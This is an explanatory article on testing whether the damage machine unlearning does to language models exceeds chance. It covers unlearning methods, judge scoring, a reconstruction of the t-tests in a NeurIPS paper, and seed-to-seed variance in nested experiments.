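# Testing whether the damage done by machine unlearning exceeds chance

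## What unlearning damage is, and why a lower score may be chance

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. In large language models, the chosen part may be personal data, copyrighted text, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning often weakens the rest too. For example, a model that no longer explains how to make a pathogen may also give poor answers about ordinary virology. Researchers usually estimate this unwanted loss, or damage, by scoring the model's answers before and after unlearning.

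Scores also change by chance, because both unlearning and the way a language model writes answers involve random choices. A lower score after unlearning can therefore come from damage, chance or both. Researchers use statistical tests to judge whether chance alone could plausibly explain the drop.

### How unlearning works, and why it spills over

The cleanest solution would be to train the model again from scratch without the unwanted material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, take that retrained model as the ideal and note that producing it is often intractable. Practical methods start instead from the finished model, called the original model, and continue its training for a short while on two bodies of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence should go. The retain set holds data that should keep everything else in place. Fan, Wang and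 colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as a search for model weights that make one sum small:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The forget loss is high while the model still behaves as the forget set taught it to, and the retain loss is high when the model does badly on the retain set. The weight λ sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting.

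The forget set does not have to be a subset of the training data. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) use examples that represent a general concept, such as harmfulness. Since they cannot retrain a large model as a baseline, they compare the unlearned model with the original on ordinary prompts, and most measurements of damage do the same.

Four methods recur in this research:

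- LLMU, the method of Yao and colleagues, applies gradient ascent to the forget set (training in reverse, so that the model's prediction error there rises), trains the model towards random, mismatched answers to the same prompts, and penalises drift from the original model on normal text.
- GAKL pairs gradient ascent with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the original and the changing model's predictions on the retain set; *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented author biographies, calls it KL Minimization.
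- NPO, short for Negative Preference Optimization, borrows from training on human preferences: each answer in the forget set counts as a rejected answer, with no preferred answer beside it.
- RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, disturbs the model's internal activations: as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, training pushes the activations on forget data towards a random vector and holds those on retain data close to the original model's.

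Gradient ascent is the crudest of these ingredients, because it can raise prediction error without limit. Zhang and colleagues found that ascent on its own soon leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general performance falls to zero and the model writes gibberish. They designed NPO so that its loss has a lower bound, and prove that it moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

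Gentler methods still damage knowledge close to their target. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used an early activation-based method to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The unlearned model scored about as well as before in college biology and college computer science, but its scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed knowledge. They say that unlearning "inherently reduces model capabilities".

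### Multiple choice and judged answers

Measuring such losses takes the least compute with a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. For each question, the evaluator takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, then counts how many answers are right. Users will ask the model to write sentences, but the benchmark doesn't, so a model could in principle lose the ability to write coherent text and still rank the correct letter first.

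So researchers also ask open questions and have a second language model, the judge, give each written answer a grade, called the judge score. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed. They used a scale from 1 to 10, on which a 1 typically meant an incomplete or gibberish answer. The judge's instructions are written in ordinary prose. An example in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asks the judge to begin with a short explanation and to evaluate the answer impartially, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

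Sometimes the two kinds of measurement agree. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied LLMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2%, and the score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a judge model grades, fell from 8.07 to 5.17. Ko and colleagues warn, though, that multiple choice may overestimate how much survives, and Fan and colleagues supply a stark case. They applied NPO and RMU to Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, and tested both results on choosing and on writing:

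| Test | What the model must do | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | choose an option | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | choose an option | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | write out an answer to a maths problem | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | write a text that follows instructions | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The two models score about the same on the multiple-choice rows, but the NPO model scored zero on GSM8K. Evidence from a smaller model suggests why. Fan and colleagues found that NPO pushed the scores of all four answer letters down to similar low values, while the most likely next words were fragments of malformed text. Automatic rules rather than a judge scored the written answers in this comparison, so a judge's quirks cannot explain the gap.

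Each cell of that table holds a single figure and doesn't show how much it would change if someone repeated the unlearning. This hardly matters for a gap of 0.90, but it matters a great deal for the gap of 0.04 on MMLU.

The choice of judge adds some uncertainty to the score. Fan and colleagues used three automatic judges to check whether the original model's answers contained the reference facts, and the scores were 0.70, 0.72 and 0.62. Scores from before and after unlearning are comparable only if they come from the same judge.

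### Two runs, two averages

Suppose a laboratory runs unlearning twice on the same model, with the same method, data and settings. Only the random choices differ, such as the order of the training examples and the words each model samples when it answers. A judge then grades both models' answers to five harmless questions. All the numbers are invented.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
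| Original model | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Unlearned model, run A | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Unlearned model, run B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 |

A laboratory that did only run A would report a full point of damage, and one that did only run B would report none, even though both had followed the procedure correctly.

Real experiments show similar wobble. Doshi and Stickland call the training of both LLMU and RMU "highly stochastic" and saw performance vary significantly between saved versions of a model at identical settings. Yao and colleagues even found a gain: on one small model, the quality score for normal prompts rose from −3.599 to −2.982 after unlearning, which they think came from randomness in sampling. If luck can raise a score that far, it can lower one just as far. (A second model in the same experiment rose by about as much, which makes pure luck a little less convincing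 there.)

Suppose the laboratory adds two more runs, with averages of 6.4 and 6.6. The mean, or ordinary average, of the four run averages (6.0, 7.0, 6.4 and 6.6) is 6.5, half a point below the original model.

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. To calculate it, one squares each value's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by one less than the number of values, and takes the square root. Here the squares are 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52. Dividing by three gives 0.173, and the square root of that is 0.42.

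The standard error measures how much the mean would typically vary if the laboratory repeated the whole set of four runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 0.42 / 2, or 0.21. Extra runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same. With sixteen runs, the standard error would be about 0.10.

A test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the method leaves the average at 7.0. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from what the null hypothesis predicts as the observed one, if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this definition must also assume that every other assumption behind the calculation is true.

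In the example, the drop of 0.5 is 2.4 standard errors. A t-test, the standard test for a mean from few observations, gives a p-value of about 0.10. This assumes that the runs are independent, that their averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and that 7.0 is the original model's exact level. Under those assumptions, if a method did no damage on average, about one in ten sets of four runs would still produce a result at least this extreme, in either direction.

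This does not mean that the method has a 10% chance of being harmless. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the method is harmless, so it cannot also be the probability that it is. This confusion is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misreadings of this kind in every group.

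Researchers usually fix a cut-off in advance, most often 0.05, and call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below it. Any such rule can lead to two kinds of error. One is a false positive, or type I error, in which the test indicates damage although the null hypothesis is true. With a cut-off of 0.05, this happens in about one in twenty tests of a harmless method, provided the other assumptions hold.

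The opposite error is to miss damage that exists. A test's power is the probability that it detects damage of a given size. If the method truly lowered the score by half a point on average, and runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.42, an experiment with four runs would reach significance a little less than 40% of the time. With ten runs, it would do so about 90% of the time. The p-value of 0.10 from four runs is therefore poor evidence that the method is safe. Greenland and colleagues make the same point about small studies in general, where noise can hide even large effects.

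### Three questions behind one p-value

A reader may take "the drop was significant, p < 0.05" as the answer to any of three questions, each of which requires different evidence.

One question is whether the particular unlearned model from run A is worse than the original. A company about to release that model needs to know this. The model's weights are fixed, so asking it more questions and sampling more answers will settle the matter without repeating the unlearning. But even a thousand more answers from this model would provide no information about the model from run B.

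A researcher choosing between LLMU and RMU needs to know whether a method makes models worse on average. Testing this requires repeating the unlearning and measuring the spread between runs, which is 0.42 in the example. The standard deviation of 1.58 among the five grades within run A describes how unevenly one model answers different questions. If an analyst treats every answer from run A as a separate trial of the method, the standard error shrinks with each added question, even though there is still only one run. The p-value can then become tiny, and it may be sound for that model, but the analyst would be wrong to read it as a result about the method.

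Neither a p-value nor a finding of statistical significance measures how large a loss is or shows whether it matters. This is one of six principles in a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists. With ten thousand independent answers from each model and a standard deviation of 1.6, a drop of 0.05 on the ten-point scale would pass the usual cut-off for significance, but hardly any user would notice it. Lytsy and colleagues list confusing statistical with practical importance among the common errors.

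A confidence interval is more useful for judging the size of a loss. It gives the range of effects that the data do not contradict at the chosen cut-off. For the four invented runs, the 95% interval extends from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.2, so four runs are too few to establish whether the method is harmless or lowers the score by more than a point. The tolerable loss depends on what the model is for, and anyone who wants to claim that unlearning did no damage has to set that limit before running the test.

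## A two-sample t-test on judge scores, step by step

Ko and colleagues found harmless questions that unlearned models answer badly. The paper was published in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, under a slightly longer title, *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. For one method, LLMU, they also repeated the unlearning with different random choices, ran t-tests on the judge scores and published three p-values. The paper doesn't show the calculation behind the p-values, but readers can reconstruct most of it from the means and standard deviations printed beside them.

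### Harmless questions beside harmful ones

The search was for what Ko and colleagues call knowledge holes. A prompt reveals a knowledge hole if it is a well-formed question, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer. The last condition excludes failures on the removed material, since unlearning is meant to cause those.

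For LLMU, GAKL and NPO, the forget set was 50 harmful samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The samples covered topics such as drug abuse, weapons and banned substances. The retain set was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

To build the adjacent set, Ko and colleagues had a language model pick four key terms from each of 50 harmful samples and write one safe, general question about each term, which gave 200 questions. In the example they gave the model, one key term from a text on building a pipe bomb is potassium nitrate, and the resulting question is about the compound's uses in agriculture. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then discarded malformed questions and any that a sample from the forget set could help to answer, which left 161.

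No unlearned model had any part in writing or choosing these questions. This matters for a test of damage, since prompts that someone had picked because an unlearned model failed on them would show a drop almost by construction. (The latent set comes from a search that rewards such failures.)

### One run of each method

The main experiment used one unlearned model per method. For LLMU, GAKL and NPO, Ko and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about seven billion weights. They trained only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and stopped when a second language model no longer found harmful content in the answers to forget-set prompts. For RMU, they took a model that Li and colleagues had already released and tested it on 105 questions of their own, built in much the same way from biology texts.

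| Method | Adjacent prompts | Judge score before | Judge score after | Answers graded 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 161 | 7.261 | 3.453 | 38.5% |
| GAKL | 161 | 7.261 | 2.255 | 75.2% |
| NPO | 161 | 7.261 | 3.658 | 31.7% |
| RMU | 105 | 7.848 | 4.495 | 45.7% |

None of the original models' answers to these questions received a 1, but three quarters did after GAKL. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU hardly changed by comparison, falling from 0.535 to 0.512 after LLMU and to 0.516 after GAKL.

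The judge also rated five qualities of each answer from 1 to 5, which gives some idea of what a low grade means. After LLMU, relevance fell from 4.94 to 2.64 and accuracy from 4.69 to 2.45, while fluency fell less, from 4.75 to 3.08. So the LLMU model often still wrote passable sentences that had little to do with the question.

We can't tell from a single run of LLMU how much the results vary between runs. A drop of 3.8 points on a ten-point scale could therefore still be due to chance, even though it looks far too large for that.

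### Three seeds, three sets of answers, three judges

In an appendix, Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment to check whether their findings held when they changed the training technique, the judge and the random choices. They adjusted all the model's weights instead of a small added set. This kind of training had been more sensitive in early trials, so they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, from 0.00005 to 0.000001.

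Running the unlearning with three seeds produced three unlearned models. Each model answered all the prompts three times, with fresh sampling each time, which gave nine sets of answers. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini) graded the answers.

For the adjacent set, each judge therefore graded 161 × 9 = 1,449 answers from unlearned models. Averaging the 161 grades within each set of answers turns these into nine run averages. The published results are the mean and standard deviation across runs:

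| Prompts | Judge | Score before | Score after | Graded 1, before | Graded 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent set | GPT-4o mini | 7.33 ± 0.12 | 5.24 ± 2.05 | 0.00% | 24.22% |
| Adjacent set | GPT-4.1 mini | 7.61 ± 0.05 | 5.45 ± 2.13 | 0.00% | 22.36% |
| Adjacent set | o3-mini | 7.95 ± 0.03 | 5.78 ± 2.11 | 0.62% | 21.46% |
| Latent set | GPT-4o mini | 6.25 ± 0.11 | 2.36 ± 0.38 | 0.56% | 61.30% |
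| Latent set | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.51 ± 0.07 | 2.44 ± 0.49 | 0.33% | 58.67% |
| Latent set | o3-mini | 6.50 ± 0.16 | 2.51 ± 0.45 | 2.11% | 58.30% |

The average on MT-Bench barely changed, from 6.70 to 6.62.

The figures after the ± sign must describe the spread of run averages, not of single grades. Judges normally give whole numbers, and whole numbers with a mean of 7.33 have a standard deviation of at least 0.47, which occurs when every grade is 7 or 8. A spread of 0.12 is therefore too small to come from single grades.

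On the adjacent set, that spread grew from about a tenth of a point between the original model's run averages to about two points between those of the unlearned models. The main experiment's LLMU score of 3.453 is less than one standard deviation below the repeated runs' mean of 5.24. This comparison is loose because the two experiments trained the model differently. Still, someone with only the single run would have estimated the damage at 3.8 points, while the average over the repeated runs was 2.1.

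Ko and colleagues then compared the adjacent-set scores before and after unlearning with what they call "independent two-sample t-tests". The p-values were 0.016 for GPT-4o mini, 0.016 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.015 for o3-mini. They conclude that the drop "is not due to random chance, even considering the observed variance".

### Student's test and Welch's test

A t-test on four runs against a fixed level of 7.0 involves one uncertain average. Here both averages are uncertain, because the original model's score also varies from one set of answers to the next. A two-sample t-test divides the gap between the averages by a standard error that covers both:

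t = (m₁ − m₂) / SE

In this formula, m₁ is the mean before unlearning and m₂ the mean after it. The standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, and the numbers of runs are n₁ and n₂. A t near zero means the gap between the means is small compared with the usual chance variation. Two common ways of calculating the standard error, SE, lead to two different tests.

Student's t-test, the older one, assumes that the true variance is the same in both groups. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) It then makes sense to merge the two estimates into one, giving more weight to the larger group:

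pooled variance = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

SE = √[pooled variance × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Welch's t-test does not assume equal variances. Each group contributes its own variance, divided by its own number of runs:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Converting t into a p-value requires the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate the spread. A single group of n values has n − 1 degrees of freedom, because once the mean is known, the last value follows from the others. With few degrees of freedom, the estimated spread may be far from the true spread, so t must be larger to reach a given p-value. For p = 0.05, t must be 2.31 with 8 degrees of freedom, 2.12 with 16, and 1.96 with a very large number.

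Student's test has n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom. For Welch's test the number comes from an approximation:

df = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

The result always lies between the smaller of n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1 and Student's value of n₁ + n₂ − 2. If one group supplies nearly all the variation, the result is close to that group's n − 1, because the other group adds almost nothing to the uncertainty in the gap. Some statisticians skip the formula and use the smaller of n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1, a cautious shortcut that Emory University's *Comparing Means (Independent Samples)* mentions.

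Like the t-test on a single group of runs, both tests assume that the runs are independent, within and between groups, and that the run averages have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The shape matters less as the number of runs grows, but nine is not many. For small samples with unequal variances, Emory University prefers to replace the t-distribution with the Wilcoxon test, which uses the rank order of the values. That test requires the individual run averages, but Ko and colleagues published only the means and standard deviations of these averages.

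When the groups are the same size, the two formulas for SE give the same result, so t is the same too. Student's test uses more degrees of freedom and so gives a smaller p-value. The phrase "independent two-sample t-test" can refer to either version. In SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, the function for this test assumes equal variances by default, so it runs Student's test unless the user turns that assumption off.

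### Reconstructing the published p-values

Ko and colleagues do not state which version of the t-test they used or how many runs they counted. Both can be checked, because a t-test needs only each group's mean, standard deviation and size. Statistical packages offer procedures that run the test from these values, such as NCSS's *Two-Sample T-Test from Means and SD's*.

The calculations below do not appear in the paper. They are a recomputation from its rounded table, and they assume two-sided tests and, to begin with, nine runs in each group. For GPT-4o mini, Welch's test goes as follows:

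1. The gap between the means is 7.33 − 5.24 = 2.09.
2. The original model contributes 0.12² / 9 = 0.0016 to the squared standard error, and the unlearned models contribute 2.05² / 9 = 0.4669.
3. The standard error is the square root of the sum, √0.4685, or 0.6845.
4. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives t = 2.09 / 0.6845 = 3.05.
5. The degrees of freedom are 0.4685² / (0.0016²/8 + 0.4669²/8), or about 8.05.
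6. A t of 3.05 with 8.05 degrees of freedom has a p-value of 0.016.

That is the published value. The other two judges match as well, and Student's test fails for all three:

| Judge | Gap | t | p, Welch (recomputed) | p, Student (recomputed) | p, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.09 | 3.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.16 | 3.04 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| o3-mini | 2.17 | 3.08 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.015 |

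If this reconstruction is right, Ko and colleagues chose the more suitable test, because the variances before and after unlearning are clearly unequal. The variance after unlearning is nearly 300 times the variance before it with GPT-4o mini as judge, and almost 5,000 times with o3-mini.

The match also depends on having nine runs per group. For GPT-4o mini, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.024 with eight runs per group and about 0.01 with ten. Using the number of prompts, 161, as the sample size would raise t to about 13 and make the p-value extremely small, so the sample size cannot have been the number of prompts. Student's test doesn't give 0.016 for any equal group size, since its p-value is about 0.020 with seven runs per group and about 0.012 with eight.

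A one-sided Student's test, which counts only a drop as evidence against the null hypothesis, would coincidentally match all three published values after rounding if each group had six runs. But the experiment had no obvious group of six, and the percentages rule out six runs for the unlearned models. In the table, o3-mini gave a grade of 1 to 21.46% of these models' answers, which is 311 of 1,449 with nine runs. Six runs would make 966 answers, and no whole number out of 966 rounds to 21.46%. No other number of runs below nine fits either, provided that every answer received a grade.

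It is harder to tell how many runs were averaged for the original model. Three would be a natural number, since the original model has no unlearning seeds and can only be run again on the same questions. With three runs before unlearning and nine after, the original model's contribution to the squared standard error rises from 0.0016 to 0.0048, which is still tiny compared with 0.4669. Welch's test then gives the same three p-values after rounding, whereas the cautious shortcut would allow only 2 degrees of freedom and give a p-value of about 0.09. The p-values therefore suggest nine runs after unlearning but don't settle the number before it.

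### What a p-value of 0.016 means here

The null hypothesis is that LLMU, trained in this way, does not change the average judge score on these 161 prompts. If this and the test's other assumptions hold, about 16 in 1,000 repetitions of the whole experiment would produce a t at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, this is significant evidence that the method lowers the average.

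A small p-value from this test cannot rule out chance, although Ko and colleagues conclude that it does. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, from the American Statistical Association (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), says that p-values do not measure "the probability that the data were produced by random chance alone". A small p-value casts doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation, but it cannot show which is at fault.

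Although the damage is statistically significant, its size is very uncertain. Under the same assumptions as before, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o mini runs from a loss of about 0.5 points to about 3.7. Users might notice slightly poorer answers at the lower end, while the average answer would be close to useless at the upper end.

There is reason to think the null hypothesis was never very plausible, whatever the p-value. In the supplementary data for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*, De Winter urges caution about software that favours Welch's test, partly because two groups with different variances but equal means are often unrealistic to test for, since a difference in means usually comes with a difference in spread. The unlearning data fit this description well. For LLMU to scatter its results by two points and still leave the average at 7.33, runs that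 scored around 9 would have to balance its failures, and there is no reason to expect unlearning to improve ordinary answers that much.

De Winter suggests comparing whole distributions instead of means, with tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Anderson–Darling. This would suit someone who wants to know whether LLMU changes the scores in any way. It would be less useful to someone choosing between LLMU and another method, because that choice depends on how much damage each does on average and how often a run goes badly wrong.

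Even with this large spread, at least one of the three unlearned models was clearly worse than the original model, unless their scores vary far more between sets of answers than the original's do. The nine scores average 5.24, so at least one set of answers scored 5.24 or lower. That is two points or more below the original model, whose own averages vary by about 0.12. It remains uncertain how typical that unlearned model is of LLMU.

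All three judges graded the same answers from the same three unlearned models, so their p-values are not three separate confirmations either. Their agreement shows that the drop is not specific to GPT-4o mini, which had also filtered the questions, but an unlucky set of seeds would have affected all three results. The p-values are so similar because the gap was about as large as the standard deviation for every judge, which gives a t of about 3 with nine runs.

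Everything so far also treats the nine run averages as nine independent results, although each unlearned model supplied three of them.

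## How much unlearning results differ from seed to seed

The three unlearned models in the repeated experiment by Ko and colleagues all came from one original model. Their scores show how much the result varies when someone repeats only the unlearning, but not how much it would vary if someone also trained the original model again. For some unlearning methods, training the original model again adds far more variation than repeating the unlearning.

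### What the two kinds of seed randomise

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random choices, and a different seed produces a different one. (Two runs with the same seed can still differ slightly, because some calculations on graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order.)

The training seed sets the random choices made in training the original model, such as its initial weights and the order of its training examples. The unlearning seed sets the random choices within one run of the unlearning method. Depending on the method, these may include the order of the forget and retain examples, the mismatched answers that LLMU trains towards, or the random vector that RMU uses.

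Two original models trained with different seeds can score equally well on a test and still store their knowledge in different weights. An unlearning method that preserves knowledge of ordinary virology in one model may damage it in the other. Repeating the unlearning on the first model alone will not reveal this.

A deterministic unlearning method makes no random choices, so ten runs from the same original model give ten identical unlearned models, and the standard deviation between them is zero. But we can't tell from these runs what the method would do to another original model.

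### The variance of a nested experiment

A nested experiment repeats both steps. Researchers train I original models with different training seeds, run the unlearning J times on each, and average the scores of all I × J unlearned models. If they choose all the seeds independently, the average has this variance:

variance of the average = (training variance + unlearning variance / J) / I

The training variance measures how much the typical unlearning result varies from one original model to another. The unlearning variance measures how much the result varies when unlearning is repeated on the same original model.

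All J unlearning runs on one original model share that model's peculiarities, so averaging them does not reduce the training variance. Their run-to-run differences are independent, so averaging divides the unlearning variance by J. Averaging over I independent original models then divides the resulting total variance by I, which gives the formula.

More unlearning runs therefore shrink only one of the two terms. With a single training seed, the variance of the average cannot fall below the training variance, no matter how many unlearning runs are averaged. A single seed also gives no estimate of that variance, so the researcher cannot tell how much uncertainty is missing.

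The intraclass correlation expresses the balance between the two sources as one number:

intraclass correlation = training variance / (training variance + unlearning variance)

A value near 1 means that almost all the variation comes from the training seed, so repeated runs on the same original model give nearly the same result. A value near 0 means that the choice of original model hardly matters.

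### Splitting a compute budget

Training a new original model usually costs much more than another unlearning run, so a researcher with limited compute has to trade one against the other. Each training seed costs one training run plus J unlearning runs, including their evaluation. For a fixed total cost, the variance of the average is smallest when

J = √[(training cost / unlearning cost) × (unlearning variance / training variance)]

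The budget then determines I. Repeated unlearning is worthwhile when training takes a lot of compute or when the unlearning runs vary a lot. If the intraclass correlation is close to 1, the formula gives a J below 1, and one unlearning run per training seed is best.

Take an invented example in which training an original model costs 16 hours, and unlearning it and grading the answers costs one. The training variance of the judge score is 0.16 and the unlearning variance is 0.09, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.64. The rule gives J = √(16 × 0.09 / 0.16) = 3. With 190 hours available, the researcher could choose among these designs:

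| Training seeds (I) | Unlearning runs per seed (J) | Hours used | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 190 | 0.1605 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 10 | 182 | 0.0241 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 3 | 190 | 0.0190 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 1 | 187 | 0.0227 | 0.15 |

The last three designs are almost equally good, so a rough guess at the variances is enough for planning. The first is much worse, and its standard error would be misleading. A researcher with 174 runs from one original model would see a standard deviation of about 0.3 between them and calculate a standard error of 0.3 / √174, or 0.023. That is about 18 times too small as a measure of uncertainty about the method in general.

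### Seventy-five training seeds in image classification

Few people can afford to train dozens of large language models, but a small image classifier can be trained in minutes. A nested experiment on standard sets of small images used 75 training seeds, with ten unlearning seeds for each. The researchers measured forget accuracy (accuracy on the class the model was meant to forget) and retain accuracy (accuracy on the other classes). Retain accuracy is the closer of the two to a measure of damage.

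The results below are for sub-class unlearning, where the model must forget one narrow kind of image within a broader category. Variances are in squared percentage points. Each figure is an average over several forgotten classes, so the correlations cannot be calculated exactly from the variances beside them.

| Method | Training variance, retain accuracy | Unlearning variance, retain accuracy | Intraclass correlation, retain accuracy | Intraclass correlation, forget accuracy |
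|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 22.68 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| SSD, deterministic code | 0.61 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UNSIR | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Random Labels | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Its retain accuracy depended almost entirely on the training seed. Random Labels assigns random wrong labels to the images to be forgotten, then trains on them together with the retain set. The unlearning seed mattered more for this method, accounting for about four fifths of the variation in forget accuracy. Bad Teacher and UNSIR fell between the two.

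The intraclass correlation does not show whether the variation is large enough to matter. Retain accuracy varied by only about 0.3 percentage points in total after Random Labels, so neither kind of seed could have much effect on a conclusion about damage, but it varied by nearly five points after SSD with its original code.

Some of the variation in retain accuracy may come from differences in the original models' accuracy, but these can't explain much of the result for SSD. Bad Teacher and Random Labels started from the same original models, and their training seeds shifted retain accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

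The deterministic version of SSD corrects an error in the original code, which averaged gradients within each batch of images before squaring them. The method calls for squaring first, and the error made the results depend on how the images were shuffled. With the correction, repeated unlearning runs gave identical results, but forget accuracy still had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between training seeds. The researchers had not retuned the method after correcting it, which may have increased that spread.

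They also calculated how many seeds a precise estimate would need. For a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide on retain accuracy, SSD with the original code would need 367 training seeds on average, though the number varied greatly between forgotten classes. UNSIR would need 16, with two unlearning runs each. Random Labels would need one, with four unlearning runs, but establishing this required an experiment with many training seeds.

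The same researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment on a search-ranking model that many users' devices train together. Ten unlearning runs from one training seed varied much less than ten runs from ten different training seeds.

### A competition that used one original model

*Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, applied each unlearning method to original models from ten seeds. In the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, contestants had to make an age-guessing model forget some of the people whose photographs it had been trained on. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers ran each entry 512 times, always from the same original model, which took less compute than training several.

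Triantafillou and colleagues later checked the competition's design against two that needed more compute. The most thorough design trained new original models for every repetition of the evaluation, while the other trained a large set once and reused it. These two gave similar scores and ranked the methods in the same order. The competition's design gave one leading entry too low a score for forgetting. That entry was the most deterministic of those they analysed, and they suggest that its single original model may have been an unlucky one.

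In their comparison, reusing a set of original models did little harm, so this may be a way to save compute. But the comparison concerns how well the methods forget, and the result could be different for damage.

### Training seeds in language models

Besides the 75-seed experiment, the same researchers ran a much smaller one on language models. They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies in which a model learns the biographies and then has to forget some of them, in this case those of 1% of the authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with five training seeds and ran each unlearning method once on each of the five resulting models.

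Some methods gave very different results from seed to seed. With gradient ascent, the five models covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes, both in how well they forgot and in model utility, TOFU's combined score for how well a model retains what it should. The measure of forgetting is a p-value, which can vary widely even among models that have forgotten equally well, but this doesn't explain the spread in model utility.

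With one unlearning run per training seed (J = 1), the spread between the five results reflects the sum of the training variance and the unlearning variance. Separating the two would take at least two unlearning runs on each original model. The experiment therefore shows that some methods give unstable results when both seeds change, but not that the training seed causes the instability. Five values also give only a rough estimate of the total variance.

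The training seed randomises less of the training in this experiment than it did for the image classifiers. It affects only the fine-tuning on the biographies, because all five models share the same much longer pre-training, which Meta carried out once.

### Why small differences can grow

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, give a reason to expect large differences after gradient ascent. They follow two copies of a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, as both unlearn the same forget set from slightly different starting weights.

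The size of each gradient-ascent step depends on the current error, so if one copy is further from the correct answers, it gets a larger push. Subtracting one copy's update from the other's cancels the correct answers and leaves only the difference between the weights. Along any direction in which the forget set gives the model information, this difference grows by a constant factor:

difference after t steps = (1 + r)ᵗ × initial difference

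The growth rate r depends on the step size and the forget set. If r is 0.05, a small difference becomes about 11 times as large after 50 steps and about 130 times after 100. Differences in other directions do not change.

Yu and colleagues apply this to models that learned the same datasets in a different order, but the algebra does not depend on why the two models differ, so it also applies to models trained with different seeds.

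They also ran an experiment with four random seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. They fine-tuned it on four datasets, one of which taught it to refuse unsafe requests, and then made it unlearn the refusals. At each step, they measured the probability the model gave to the refusal it was meant to forget. The 95% confidence intervals across seeds were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily.

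This matches the theory, although four seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, and the experiment measured forgetting, not damage. The theory covers gradient ascent on the forget set alone. Methods such as LLMU and RMU also train on retained data or penalise drift from the original model, which may limit the differences between seeds. If the spread grows with the number of steps, laboratories that stop the same method at different steps will find different amounts of seed variation.

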